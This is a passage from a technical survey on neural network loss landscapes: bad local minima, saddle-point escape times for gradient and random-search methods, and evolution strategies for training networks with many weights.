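Since 2016, researchers have proved that bad local minima exist by constructing them for almost every kind of non-linear network, including networks with more neurons than training examples. Measurements of real networks cannot show how rare these minima are, because they sample only a tiny part of the landscape. The proofs do not establish how often training ends in a bad minimum, and in experiments the share of runs that end in one has ranged from none to nearly all.

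The first constructions are much older. In 1989, Eduardo Sontag and Héctor Sussmann described a set of training examples for which a single sigmoid neuron, whose output follows an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function, has a bad minimum. In 1995, Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proved that the number of bad minima of a single neuron can grow exponentially with its number of inputs. Each input adds a weight, so in their case adding dimensions made bad minima more numerous. But their neuron could not fit its examples perfectly. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) point out in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* that when it can, every local minimum in the same setting is global. A stronger counterexample needs a network that can fit its examples well but still has bad minima.

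### Traps in ReLU networks

Three training examples are enough to create a bad local minimum of this kind. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 and the targets are 0, 1 and 0. Two ReLUs can fit these exactly, since ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) gives 0, 1 and 0. But if both hidden neurons have an input weight of 1 and a bias of −3, their values before the ReLU are −4, −3 and −2. Both neurons are then off for every example, and the network outputs only its final bias. The best final bias is the average target, 1/3, which gives a total squared error of 2/3.

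No small step improves on this. Changing the output weights has no effect, because they multiply zero. Changing a neuron's input weight and bias has no effect until the neuron switches on for some example. It first switches on at x = 1, when the weight and bias have risen by a total of more than 2, so any change to the pair shorter than √2 (about 1.41) leaves it off. A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss if it changes the final bias and otherwise leaves the loss the same.

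Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, proved that ReLU networks of any depth have such traps. If every neuron in some layer is off for all the training examples, the rest of the network receives a constant input, and the best it can do is output the average target. They also proved that better weights almost always exist if the first layer has at least three neurons. Three ReLUs can together output 1 for one chosen example and 0 for all the others, which lets the network correct its answer for that example.

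Bad local minima can also occur without dead neurons. In another of their constructions, the inputs are 5, 4, 3, 1 and −1 and the targets are 2, 1, 0, −3 and 3. A network that computes ReLU(x − 3) fits the first three examples perfectly. Its neuron is off for the last two, so both get the same output. The best shared output for targets of −3 and 3 is 0, which leaves a loss of 18. ReLU(−7x − 4) has a loss of 14, but to get below 18 the network must give the last two examples different outputs, which again takes a change of at least 1.41 to the neuron's weight and bias.

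A bad local minimum can even have every neuron switched on. If the hidden neurons in the three-example network have large positive biases, they are on for all three inputs and the network computes a straight line. The best line is flat at 1/3, with the same loss of 2/3 as before. Every nearby setting also gives a straight line, so none has a lower loss. In *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) used locally linear networks like this one to prove that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many bad minima for almost all practical datasets.

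### Smooth neurons at any width

All these traps rely on ReLUs being made of straight pieces, and similar traps proved much harder to build with smooth neurons. Świrszcz and his colleagues tried to find a bad minimum for a network with two sigmoid hidden neurons and nine weights. When they started from randomly chosen examples and adjusted them to make the slope zero, they almost always got a saddle point, as the saddle-point reply predicts. They succeeded only by starting from a carefully arranged set of examples and removing the remaining downhill directions one by one. On the resulting ten-example dataset, the network can stop at a minimum where it classifies 40% of the examples correctly, although other weights get 80%.

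This difficulty encouraged the hope that wide networks of smooth neurons have no bad minima. A theorem published in 1995 seemed to prove this for one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons with at least as many neurons as training examples. Ding and colleagues initially expected to extend the theorem. They proved that there are no bad minima with one or two training examples, for a broad class of activation functions. Their proof failed for three examples, which led them to a counterexample that refuted the theorem.

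The three examples above show how such a counterexample works. Let the network have any number of logistic hidden neurons, each with an input weight of 0, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 1, and choose the final bias so that the output is always 1/3. The logistic function curves upwards to the left of zero, so after any small change to the weights, the average of a neuron's outputs at x = −1 and x = 1 is at least as large as its output at x = 0. The same is true of the whole network, because all the output weights are positive. But the targets are 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends, so the best the network can do under this restriction is to output 1/3 everywhere. The loss therefore cannot fall below 2/3 until some hidden neuron's bias rises above zero or some output weight becomes negative. Either requires a change of length at least 1, however many hidden neurons the network has.

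Ding and colleagues proved a much more general version. It applies to networks of any depth and width whose last hidden layer has at least two neurons, with any of the common smooth activation functions. The number of examples must exceed d²/2 + 3d/2, where d is the input dimension, so at least 66 examples are needed when d is 10. For almost any set of that many input vectors, there are targets that give the network a bad minimum.

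This theorem's weakness is that it requires exactly chosen targets. In the three-example trap, changing the last target from 0 to 0.01 tilts the best line slightly, and the setting with zero input weights is no longer a critical point. Ding and colleagues removed this restriction for networks with one input, one output and a hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. If there are at least six examples and at least as many hidden neurons as examples, bad minima exist for a range of targets and survive small changes to the targets.

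### How often training fails when a perfect solution exists

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often gradient descent ends in a bad minimum. They trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher summed the outputs of k ReLUs with orthonormal weight vectors, and the student summed the outputs of n ReLUs. When n was at least k, the student could copy the teacher exactly and reach zero loss.

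They calculated the loss as an average over infinitely many normally distributed random inputs, so the results do not depend on which examples were sampled. For each size, they trained 1,000 student networks from random starting weights until the gradient was almost zero. A program using arithmetic of guaranteed precision then confirmed that nearly all the failed runs had ended within two millionths of a local minimum where every Hessian eigenvalue was positive. These runs had therefore not stopped at saddle points or plateaus that looked like minima, as may have happened in many earlier measurements.

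The table gives the share of runs that ended in a confirmed bad minimum.

| Teacher neurons | Student has no extra neurons | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | None |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | None |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | None |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | None |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | None |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | None |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | Not tested |

Without extra neurons, the share of failed attempts rose from 0.3% for six teacher neurons to 94% for twenty, while the number of weights grew from 36 to 400. More dimensions alone therefore made training less reliable. Spare neurons made it more reliable. A student with 20 neurons never failed in 1,000 attempts to copy a teacher with 18. Safran and Shamir also showed that giving both networks more inputs does not remove the minima, because a minimum of the smaller problem remains a minimum when the weights for the added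 inputs are zero.

Two extra neurons may not always be enough to avoid bad minima. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but the rate with one extra neuron also started near zero and rose steeply as the networks grew. Safran and Shamir acknowledged that bad minima might appear with two extra neurons in networks larger than those they had tried.

The minima they found were not very bad. In the smallest case, five of the six student neurons nearly matched a teacher neuron each, while the sixth pointed away from the one it should have copied. The loss was 0.025. By direct calculation, the best constant output would have a loss of about 1.02, so the trapped student had removed more than 97% of the error. With 20 neurons, the average trapped student had removed about 99%. This fits the claim that minima lie near the bottom of the landscape, although a search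 for the exact solution still fails at these minima.

Similar traps persist when the number of inputs is very large. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) predicts the loss at the minima of two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of infinitely many inputs. In simulations with 196, 392 and 784 inputs, the final losses clustered around separate predicted levels, and the clusters narrowed as the number of inputs grew.

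In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, Gamst and Walker (2017) describe a more extreme failure. They took a ReLU network with five hidden layers of five neurons and set its 136 weights by hand so that its output was a rapid sawtooth added to a simpler curve. They then trained 320,000 networks of the same shape to reproduce that output. None found the perfect fit, and nearly all learned a smooth version without the sawtooth. The perfect weights lay about 10 units from the weights where training ended, and the lowest path between them was almost flat until a steep drop close to the perfect solution. This landscape fits Minsky's remark that the deeper trouble is finding any significant peak at all. Gamst and Walker noted that a larger network could learn the sawtooth, and they regarded the smoothing as an advantage when the fine detail is noise.

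Whether training succeeds depends on the method as well as the landscape. Świrszcz and colleagues trained small networks on four examples that resemble a squashed exclusive-or. With three sigmoid hidden neurons, gradient descent succeeded in every run and Adam in none, on the same landscape. With ReLUs, gradient descent succeeded in 16% of runs with two hidden neurons, 66% with four and 86% with seven. Some of these failures may have been slow progress rather than true minima, since the success rates do not distinguish the two.

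The starting point can matter even for a single neuron. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) considers one ReLU, the student, that learns to copy another, the teacher. There are no bad minima if the student trains on infinitely many inputs from a bell curve and its output weight is always at its best value. One reason is that such inputs have no outer edge, so a neuron's threshold can't lie beyond all of them and keep it off. In simulations without these two assumptions, success depended strongly on how similar the student's starting weights were to the teacher's.

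### Wide networks have a way out of every trap

Ding and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the success of wide networks, because a local minimum can lie in a flat region, like the stable stretches that neuron splitting creates. A search that reaches the edge of such a region can reduce the loss without first increasing it.

In a wide enough network, every bad local minimum is part of a flat region from which the loss can fall without first rising. In 1991, Timothy Poston and colleagues proved that, if a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons has more hidden neurons than training examples, every setting of the weights has a point arbitrarily close to it where a path of strictly decreasing loss starts. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (2018) extends this to deep networks that have one layer with at least as many neurons as examples, under some further assumptions.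 It also proves that networks with one hidden layer and fewer neurons than examples can have bad minima surrounded on all sides by higher loss. Some image classifiers of that period had layers this wide. The ImageNet training set has about 1.2 million images, while the widest layers of VGG and Inception had 3 million and 1.3 million neurons.

Petzka and Sminchisescu proved a similar result for deep networks with smooth, bounded, increasing activation functions such as the sigmoid. One hidden layer must have more neurons than there are examples, and no later layer may be wider than the one before it. Every bad minimum then belongs to a connected set of minima with the same loss. Arbitrarily close to that set, there is a point from which a path leads to a global minimum without the loss ever increasing. They also disproved Quynh Nguyen and Matthias Hein's 2017 conjecture that such wide networks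 have no bad minima.

The trap with logistic neurons has such a path. Each hidden neuron has an input weight of 0, so it contributes the same constant to all three outputs. The output weight of one neuron can therefore fall from 1 to −1 while the final bias rises to compensate, and the loss stays at exactly 2/3. Once two output weights have changed sign in this way, raising one neuron's input weight and lowering the other's bends the output downwards. The loss then falls to zero as the two output weights grow.

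A local random search is unlikely to follow the level part of this path. Even a search that accepts level steps has essentially no chance of drawing a change that keeps every input weight at zero and makes the changes to the output weight and the final bias offset each other exactly. The theorems guarantee that a path exists, but they do not limit its length or show that a search will find it.

### Minima that training almost never reaches

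A trap can exist at every width and still affect almost no runs in wide networks, because it requires all the neurons to be in an unfavourable position at once. For the logistic trap, the output cannot bend downwards if every neuron's output weight and bias have opposite signs. If the signs are random at the start, each neuron meets this condition with probability one half, so all of them meet it in one start in 8 with three neurons, about one in a million with 20, and about one in 10³⁰ with 100. If even one neuron has an output weight and bias of the same sign, the setting with zero input weights and an output of 1/3 is a saddle point, because that neuron can start to bend the output downwards. These probabilities are only a rough guide, because some runs that start outside this region might still enter it.

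The trap in which every ReLU is off also becomes rarer as neurons are added. If a neuron's input weight and bias come from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron is off for all three inputs with probability 1/4. The chance that a start has no active neuron is therefore one in 16 with two hidden neurons, and again about one in a million with ten.

Petzka and Sminchisescu's own examples are even less likely to occur by chance. They started from a bad minimum of a network with one hidden neuron and split that neuron repeatedly, so all the hidden neurons have identical input weights. They thought the chance of reaching such a minimum from sensible starting weights was vanishingly small, but added that starting the construction from a larger network would produce minima that are much harder to recognise. In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*,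 Ding, Li and Sun (2026) proved that any surviving minima lie on the same flat surface as saddle points, however many copies replace a neuron at an ordinary local minimum.

Safran and Shamir's measurements show, however, that a large share of runs can fail in small networks with no spare neurons. The existence proofs show only that bad minima exist, which is true both of a network that fails 94% of the time and of one that fails once in 10³⁰ attempts. Petzka and Sminchisescu concluded that explaining why training works requires considering not just the shape of the landscape but also the starting weights, the data or the noise in the method.

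### Channels to infinity

Training can also fail to reach the lowest loss even when it doesn't stop at a local minimum. In the channels that Martinelli and colleagues found beside lines of saddle points, the loss falls more and more slowly as two neurons become more alike.

To see how slowly, let the two input weight vectors be a distance 2ε apart. As ε shrinks, the gap between the output weights, D, grows in proportion to 1/ε. The loss approaches its limit as

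L ≈ L∞ + hε²,

where h is a positive constant, so the remaining excess is proportional to 1/D² and the slope along the channel to 1/D³. If the excess is 0.01 when D is 10, the slope is 0.002. When D is 100, the excess is 0.0001 and the slope is 0.000002. Gradient descent moves at a speed proportional to the slope, so reaching a gap ten times larger takes about 10,000 times as long. Martinelli and colleagues used accurate solvers that follow the slope in very small steps, and even with small networks they never got 1/ε beyond a few hundred.

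Such a run seems to have reached a flat minimum, but the loss curves increasingly sharply in other directions, and the largest curvature grows in proportion to 1/ε². Gradient descent with a learning rate η becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so it stalls when ε is roughly proportional to √η. Making the learning rate 100 times smaller therefore lets gradient descent go only ten times further along the channel.

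Martinelli and colleagues found that a substantial share of runs from ordinary random starting weights ended in channels. They found channels in networks with one or several hidden layers, and runs ended in them more often when the function to be learned was rougher. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending in a channel is not necessarily bad. In one example with two hidden neurons, the best solution was at the end of a channel. In the limit, the pair of neurons acts partly as a gate, with one signal controlling how much of another passes through. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models too, but had not yet measured how often they occur there.

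A channel is worse for a local random search than for gradient descent. Suppose the two output weights are 50 and −50. Changing one input weight by 0.01 then affects the output as much as a change of 0.5 would in a neuron with an output weight of 1. A random step changes the input weights along with everything else, so a step long enough to make progress along the channel nearly always raises the loss. A step short enough to avoid this lowers the loss so little that the decrease is very hard to measure.

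## Since 2016: How hard it is for random search to leave a saddle point

A bad minimum that turns into a saddle point no longer traps a search forever, but the search still has to find the way down. Anderson left open how long that takes. Part of the answer comes from the geometry of a saddle point, and more has come since 2016 from theorems about escape times.

### The odds of a downhill step

Suppose a search over D weights is exactly at a saddle point, where the loss curves down along one axis and up along the other D − 1, all equally sharply. A step in a random direction lowers the loss only if it lies within 45° of the downward-curving axis, so that more than half of its squared length is along that axis. With two weights, half of all directions meet this condition. The fraction falls to 29% with three weights, 1.5% with ten, and about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ with 100.

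The odds fall this fast because a random direction in many dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to any given axis. The loss falls only if more than half of the step's squared length lies along the escape direction, and in D dimensions that fraction averages 1/D. Every two extra rising directions more than halve the chance of a downhill step. With 100 weights, a search that measured the loss a thousand times a second would take about 230,000 years, on average, to find its first downhill step.

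If half of the directions lead down, the chance is 50% for any number of weights, because swapping the rising and falling directions leaves the calculation unchanged. The next table gives the chances for 100 weights, again assuming equal curvatures.

| Falling directions out of 100 | Random steps that lower the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | One in 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | One in 2.4 billion |
| 20 | One in 220,000 |
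| 30 | One in 530 |
| 40 | One in 13 |
| 50 | Half |

So whether a random search will leave a point depends much more on the point's index than on the fact that it is a saddle point. The search soon leaves a point with 30 escape directions out of 100, but a point with only one is practically as hard to leave as a minimum. Where Sankar and Balasubramanian's image classifiers stopped training, about one eigenvalue in eight was negative, which is towards the hard end of this range.

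The chance that a random step lowers the loss also depends on how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The average change in loss over all directions is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If the one falling direction curves 99 times as sharply as each of the 99 rising ones, the sum is zero and about 32% of steps lead down. With two weights, the chance of a step leading down is 14% for the loss 20x² − y², 50% for x² − y², and 70% for x² − 4y².

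Taking shorter steps at the saddle point doesn't help. Halving a step divides the change in loss by four, so a step that raised the loss still raises it. This holds as long as the step is short enough for the curvature to describe the landscape.

### On a slope, half the steps work but each gains little

Away from critical points, about half of all small steps lower the loss, whatever the number of weights D, but the gain from each step shrinks as D grows. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient has an average size of √(2/π)/√D, or about 0.8/√D. A random downhill step therefore lowers the loss, on average, by about 8% as much as a gradient descent step of the same length with 100 weights, and by about 0.08% as much with a million.

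This causes the √P slowdown that Cauwenberghs calculated. Where curvature limits the step length, the best length shrinks by the same factor of 0.8/√D, and the loss drops about 0.64/D as much as it does with gradient descent.

Together, these two results imply that a search with a fixed step length can slow almost to a halt before it reaches a saddle point. Suppose the loss is the saddle function with 100 weights, and each trial changes every weight by about 0.01. At a distance of 1 from the saddle point, along the rising directions, roughly 31% of the trials lower the loss. At a distance of 0.1, fewer than one in 10,000 do, although the slope there is not zero.

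### Going around the saddle point

A search that adjusts its step length can do much better. The usual rule lengthens the step after each success and shortens it by a smaller factor after each failure, so that about one trial in five succeeds. Researchers call accept-if-better search with this kind of rule the (1+1) evolution strategy, although it does not average its trials.

The rule might freeze the search at a saddle point. If the saddle point has one falling direction and equal curvatures, fewer than one in five steps succeed once there are four weights, so the rule keeps shortening the step. In *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017), Glasmachers could rule out freezing only where more than a fifth of tiny steps from the saddle point succeed, and he proved that freezing can happen at some saddle points with sharp ridges.

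In practice the method got past even very lopsided saddle points, and Glasmachers (2021) explained why in *The (1+1)-ES Reliably Overcomes Saddle Points*. He proved that at any quadratic saddle point whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, the search reaches a point with lower loss than the saddle point after finitely many trials, with probability one. While the search is still above the saddle point, sufficiently short steps succeed about half the time, and the accepted steps also carry it sideways along the escape direction. This sideways displacement tends to grow relative to the shrinking distance to the saddle point, until the search has gone around without having to find the narrow cone of downhill directions at the saddle point itself.

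Glasmachers did not estimate how long this takes, but a rough calculation is possible for the saddle with equal curvatures. A well-tuned search of this kind needs about 3.5D trials to halve its distance from the saddle point along the rising directions. Over that time it drifts sideways by about 1/√D of the distance. Later halvings do not reduce this drift, so after about log₂ √D halvings it exceeds the remaining distance along the rising directions. For 100 weights, that takes three or four halvings, or a little over a thousand trials.

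The contrast with 7 × 10¹⁵ shows how much the odds depend on where the search starts. The very low odds apply to a search that starts exactly at the saddle point, or that approaches it with steps too long for the distance left. Escape by drift requires a quadratic landscape and steps that can keep shrinking, and any noise in the measured loss limits how small they can get. Glasmachers also excluded plateaus and non-strict saddle points, both of which occur in the losses of deep networks.

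### Gradient descent almost never stops at a strict saddle

Gradient descent escapes by a simpler mechanism. Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point along each eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ the eigenvalue. On x² − y², with eigenvalues 2 and −2 and a step size of ¼, each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. Gradient descent reaches y = 1 in 12 steps from y = 0.01, and in 35 steps from y = one millionth. It converges to the saddle point only if it starts at exactly y = 0, which has probability zero for a random start.

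Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, extended this to all smooth functions whose curvature has an upper limit L. If the step size is below 1/L, gradient descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. Near the saddle point, the positions from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space, so they have no volume. Steps this short can be reversed, and running them backwards from that surface gives every other start that converges to the saddle point. These starts have no volume either.

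A follow-up, *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017), covers several other methods, including one that updates a block of weights at a time. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removes the assumption that critical points are isolated. This matters for neural networks because neuron splitting and other redundancies produce whole lines of critical points. None of these theorems covers non-strict saddle points or gives an escape time.

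### How long gradient descent can take

In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) built a smooth function on which gradient descent passes D saddle points in a row before it reaches a minimum. From an ordinary random start in a cube, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with D.

The delay arises because, while the search waits for one coordinate to grow, it also shrinks the coordinates along which it will later have to escape. With the multipliers from the last example, a wait of t steps halves the next coordinate t times, and growing it back takes about 1.7t more steps. Each further saddle point multiplies the total time by about 2.7, so ten in a row take some 8,000 times as long as the first alone. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) gives an example of exponential delay with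 only two weights.

Adding a little noise prevents the build-up. If a random nudge restores the relevant coordinate to about 0.001, each wait lasts about 17 steps, however many saddle points came before. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved a general guarantee for this approach. Their method runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient becomes small, then moves the weights to a random point in a tiny ball around their current position and continues. If the loss has not fallen enough after a set number of steps, the method stops and returns the point from before the nudge.

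The nudge is a random step, so only about 1/√D of its length lies along the escape direction. That is enough even if the nudge doesn't lower the loss, because gradient descent amplifies this small component and makes up for the factor of √D in a number of steps proportional to log D. On the saddle function above, going from 100 weights to a million adds about 11 steps. The starting points that would still get stuck form a thin band, which the nudge almost always misses.

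Theorems of this kind give an upper limit on the number of steps needed to reach a point where the slope is at most ε and no direction curves down more sharply than √(ρε), where ρ bounds how quickly the curvature changes. Jin and colleagues proved a limit proportional to log⁴(D)/ε². The number of steps required by the method in *Escaping From Saddle Points* grew at least as fast as D⁴.

A bad local minimum meets this target, and so does the origin of (1 − abc)², the non-strict saddle point of the chain of three weights, where the slope and curvature are both zero. Fast escape from strict saddles therefore doesn't prevent a search from stalling on the plateaus of deep networks or in the bad local minima of narrow ones.

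Training on small batches of examples already adds noise, and researchers have asked whether it can replace the deliberate nudges. According to *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (2018), this noise has a strong component along the directions of negative curvature in certain models. When it does, the number of steps plain stochastic gradient descent needs does not depend on D. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a limit on the number of steps proportional to D/ε⁴ for stochastic gradients with added noise, and removes the factor of D under an extra assumption about the gradients. Corlouer and colleagues' work on deep linear networks shows that even noise of the right kind may not shorten a plateau.

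Jin and colleagues assumed a single limit on the curvature over the whole space. Even the loss (1 − ab)² doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its curvature grows without bound as the weights grow. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) replaces the global limit with ones that depend on where the search starts. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) shows that the nudge can be extremely small. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which making the nudge a billion times smaller adds only about 51 steps.

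### Plain random search and its repair

Gradient descent can leave a saddle point starting with only a tiny component along the escape direction, because it amplifies that component. *On the Second-order Convergence Properties of Random Search Methods* (Lucchi, Orvieto and Solomou, 2021) studies a plain random search, which cannot do this. The search draws a direction, tries a step both ways along it, and keeps the best of the two new points and the current one. It repeats this with two step lengths, one suited to slopes and one to saddle points.

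They counted a step only if it lowered the loss by at least half the greatest possible drop for its length, which is stricter than requiring any decrease. With one falling direction and equal curvatures, the chance of such a step shrinks roughly as 2⁻ᴰ. Direct calculation gives about one in 1,800 for ten weights. Their worst-case limit on the total number of loss measurements is proportional to κᴰ/ε², where κ grows with the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the downward one. The escape by drift that Glasmachers found does not contradict this limit, because it covers the worst case and their analysis uses step lengths fixed in advance.

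Their repaired method searches for the escape direction before stepping. It starts from a random direction s and estimates the gradient a short way forward along s and a short way back. The difference between these two gradients shows how the landscape curves along s. The method subtracts a multiple of this difference from s, which shrinks the parts of s along which the landscape curves up and enlarges those along which it curves down. It then rescales s to length 1 and repeats the process.

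Suppose that the 100-weight saddle has curvatures of 1 and −1, and that the multiple is one half. Each round halves the rising parts of s and multiplies the falling part by 1.5, so the ratio of falling to rising triples. The step leads down once this ratio is above 1. A typical random direction starts with a ratio of about 0.1, and three rounds raise it to 2.7. Each round takes 4D loss measurements, so finding the way down takes 1,200 instead of 7 × 10¹⁵. In general, the repaired method needs a number of measurements proportional to D log D/ε^(8/3), which grows only slightly faster than linearly in D.

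Lucchi and colleagues tested both methods on the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered with regular ripples, starting from saddle points with a single escape direction. The repaired search escaped after one iteration. The plain search needed more than 300 iterations with 20 variables, and did not escape within the test's 500 iterations with 100 or 200 variables. Each iteration of the repaired search takes more computation, but it was also faster in elapsed time.

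Another of their tests shows that the odds are not the whole story. They started from a saddle point of the function

¼ Σ xᵢ⁴ − y Σ xᵢ + (d/2) y²,

where the sums run over d variables. At the origin, only two directions have any curvature, one falling and one rising. By direct calculation, about 6% of tiny random steps lower the function when d is 100. Yet the plain search made very slow progress at this size, and three older random or direct search methods made none. One reason is that a random step has only about a tenth of its length along the escape direction, so it gains about a hundredth of what a well-aimed step would.

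### Estimating the slope from loss values

A search can also use loss values to imitate gradient descent instead of looking for the escape direction. In *Efficiently avoiding saddle points with zero order methods*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) studied a method that, like Jabri and Flower's weight perturbation, nudges one weight at a time to estimate each slope. They proved that if the nudges shrink suitably, this method also avoids strict saddles from almost every start. With added noise, it needs about as many steps as exact gradient descent with noise. Each step takes about D loss measurements, so the total is proportional to D/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

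They tried it on a 15-variable version of Du and colleagues' chain of saddle points, known as the octopus function. The methods that estimated the gradient took as many steps as those that calculated it. When no noise was added, gradient descent with estimated gradients did better than with exact ones, because the estimation errors acted as noise. *Zeroth-Order Negative Curvature Finding* (2022) combines estimated gradients with an explicit search for escape directions, and the total number of function evaluations it needs is also proportional to D/ε².

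Measuring the loss D times before every step is impractical for a large network. Ren, Tang and Li (2022), in *Escaping Saddle Points in Zeroth-order Optimization*, proved that two measurements per step are enough. Their method is close to Spall's, but it adds a little noise to every step so that it cannot stay at an exact saddle point.

The proof was hard because the variance of the estimate's error is about D times the squared length of the gradient, so many individual steps raise the loss. Ren and colleagues showed that the errors cancel well enough over many steps for the added noise to grow along the escape direction, as it does in gradient descent. This requires a step size about D times smaller. The total number of measurements is proportional to D/ε^2.5 at worst, and to D/ε² if the downward curvature at every saddle point is reasonably strong. On octopus functions with 10 and 30 variables,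 over 30 trials, their method needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than the explicit search for escape directions and about three times fewer than Flokas and colleagues' method.

The table compares the guarantees, without constants and logarithmic factors other than those shown.

| Method | What it uses | Limit on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gradients | None; exponential in D in Du and colleagues' example |
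| Gradient descent with occasional noise | Gradients | log⁴(D)/ε² gradients |
| Plain random search | Loss values | κᴰ/ε² measurements |
| Random search that first finds the escape direction | Loss values | D log D/ε^(8/3) measurements |
| One-weight-at-a-time estimates with noise | Loss values | D/ε² measurements |
| Two-point estimates with noise | Loss values | D/ε² to D/ε^2.5 measurements |

Good methods that use only loss values are slower than gradient descent by a factor of about D. They are slower by the same factor on an ordinary slope, so saddle points add little difficulty. Other researchers have conjectured that no such method can do better than a factor of D on general smooth functions. For a network with a billion weights, this factor slows the search far more than any saddle point does.

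### Why differences work better than accept-if-better

Near the saddle point of 3x² − y², accept-if-better search rejected two opposite trials, but the difference between their losses gave Spall's method the right slope for y. The gap between the two methods widens as the number of weights grows. Suppose a search is 0.01 along the escape axis of the 100-weight saddle function and changes every weight by about 0.01. The slope along the escape axis changes the loss by roughly 0.0002, up or down, while the rising directions add about 0.01, some 50 times as much. Nearly every trial therefore raises the loss, even when it moves the right way along the escape axis.

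Curvature raises the loss equally at two opposite trials, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels this larger effect. The search can then take a step much shorter than the trials, so the sideways part of the step raises the loss only slightly. Over many trials, the progress along the escape direction adds up. Accept-if-better discards a failed trial and gets almost no information from it.

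Comparing the losses of two opposite trials shows whether the landscape slopes up or down between them, and the curvature cancels as before. The comparison doesn't show how steep the slope is, because doubling the whole loss function would leave every result unchanged. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) studies methods that can use only such comparisons. It covers convex functions, which have no saddle points, so the corresponding limits for networks remain to be worked out.

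The difference between two losses can be too small to measure. Ren and colleagues' proof uses trial steps whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/D. With a million weights, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the width is about 10⁻⁷ and the two losses differ by about two billionths. The 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning cannot resolve such a difference in a loss near 1. Wider trial steps might work in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

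### Flat directions and effective dimension

The chance that a random step from a saddle point lowers the loss depends on the curved directions, not the total number of weights, because moving in a flat direction doesn't change the loss. If a network has a million weights but only ten curved directions, nine rising and one falling, then 1.5% of random steps lower the loss, the same as with ten weights. Real networks have many Hessian eigenvalues close to zero, so their effective dimension might be far below their number of weights.

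But even very slight upward curvature adds up over a million directions. Suppose the other 999,990 directions curve up a millionth as sharply as the main ones. Together they raise the loss as much, on average, as one more main direction that curves up, and the chance that a random step leads down falls from 1.5% to about 0.8%. If they curve up a ten-thousandth as sharply, they raise the loss as much as about 100 such directions, and fewer than one step in 10²² leads down. A measured spectrum would show nearly identical spikes at zero in both cases.

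The two-point method is much less sensitive to this. On a slope, its step size is limited by the sum of the curvatures, so it is slower than gradient descent by a factor of about

(sum of the curvatures)/(largest curvature) + 2.

This factor is D + 2 if all D directions curve equally, which agrees with the theorems. In the example with a million weights, it is about 13 when the slight curvatures are a millionth of the main ones and about 110 when they are a ten-thousandth. That increase in the slight curvatures makes the two-point method less than ten times slower, but it makes a downhill step from the saddle point practically impossible for accept-if-better to find.

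## Since 2017: Random search on networks with many weights

In the worst case, a search that uses only loss values needs about a million times as many measurements as gradient descent to train a network with a million weights. But since 2017, researchers have used random search on networks with thousands to billions of weights, and have sometimes matched gradient methods with a similar amount of computation. Most of these successes come from tasks where gradient methods cannot calculate the gradient exactly, or from networks that gradient descent had already trained.

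### Evolution strategies on games and simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, a network controls a game character or a simulated robot and receives a score. Back-propagation cannot calculate how the score depends on the weights, because it cannot differentiate through the rules of the game. Gradient methods therefore estimate the gradient by having the network try random actions and strengthening those that led to a good score. Random search is at less of a disadvantage here, since both approaches rely on noisy estimates.

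In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues added a random number to every weight, played a whole game with the altered network and recorded the total score. They tried each change in both directions, replaced the scores with ranks, and moved the weights by the sum of the changes weighted by rank. Each machine could regenerate the others' random changes from a shared seed, so the machines had to exchange only one number per trial.

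The evolution strategy scored higher than A3C, a leading gradient method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lower on the other 28. It played a billion frames of each game, compared with 320 million for A3C, but used about the same amount of computation because it never ran back-propagation. With 720 processors, training took an hour per game instead of a day. On most games, the evolution strategy needed three to ten times as much play to match A3C's final score.

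The networks for simulated robots had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which gave them a few thousand weights. To match TRPO, another gradient method, the evolution strategy needed about seven times as many time steps on a hopping robot, eight times as many on a walking robot, and only 0.3 times as many on a swimming robot. These ratios are far below the number of weights. One reason is that a gradient method randomises every action, so the noise in its estimate grows with the length of the game, whereas an evolution strategy randomises the weights once, before the game starts.

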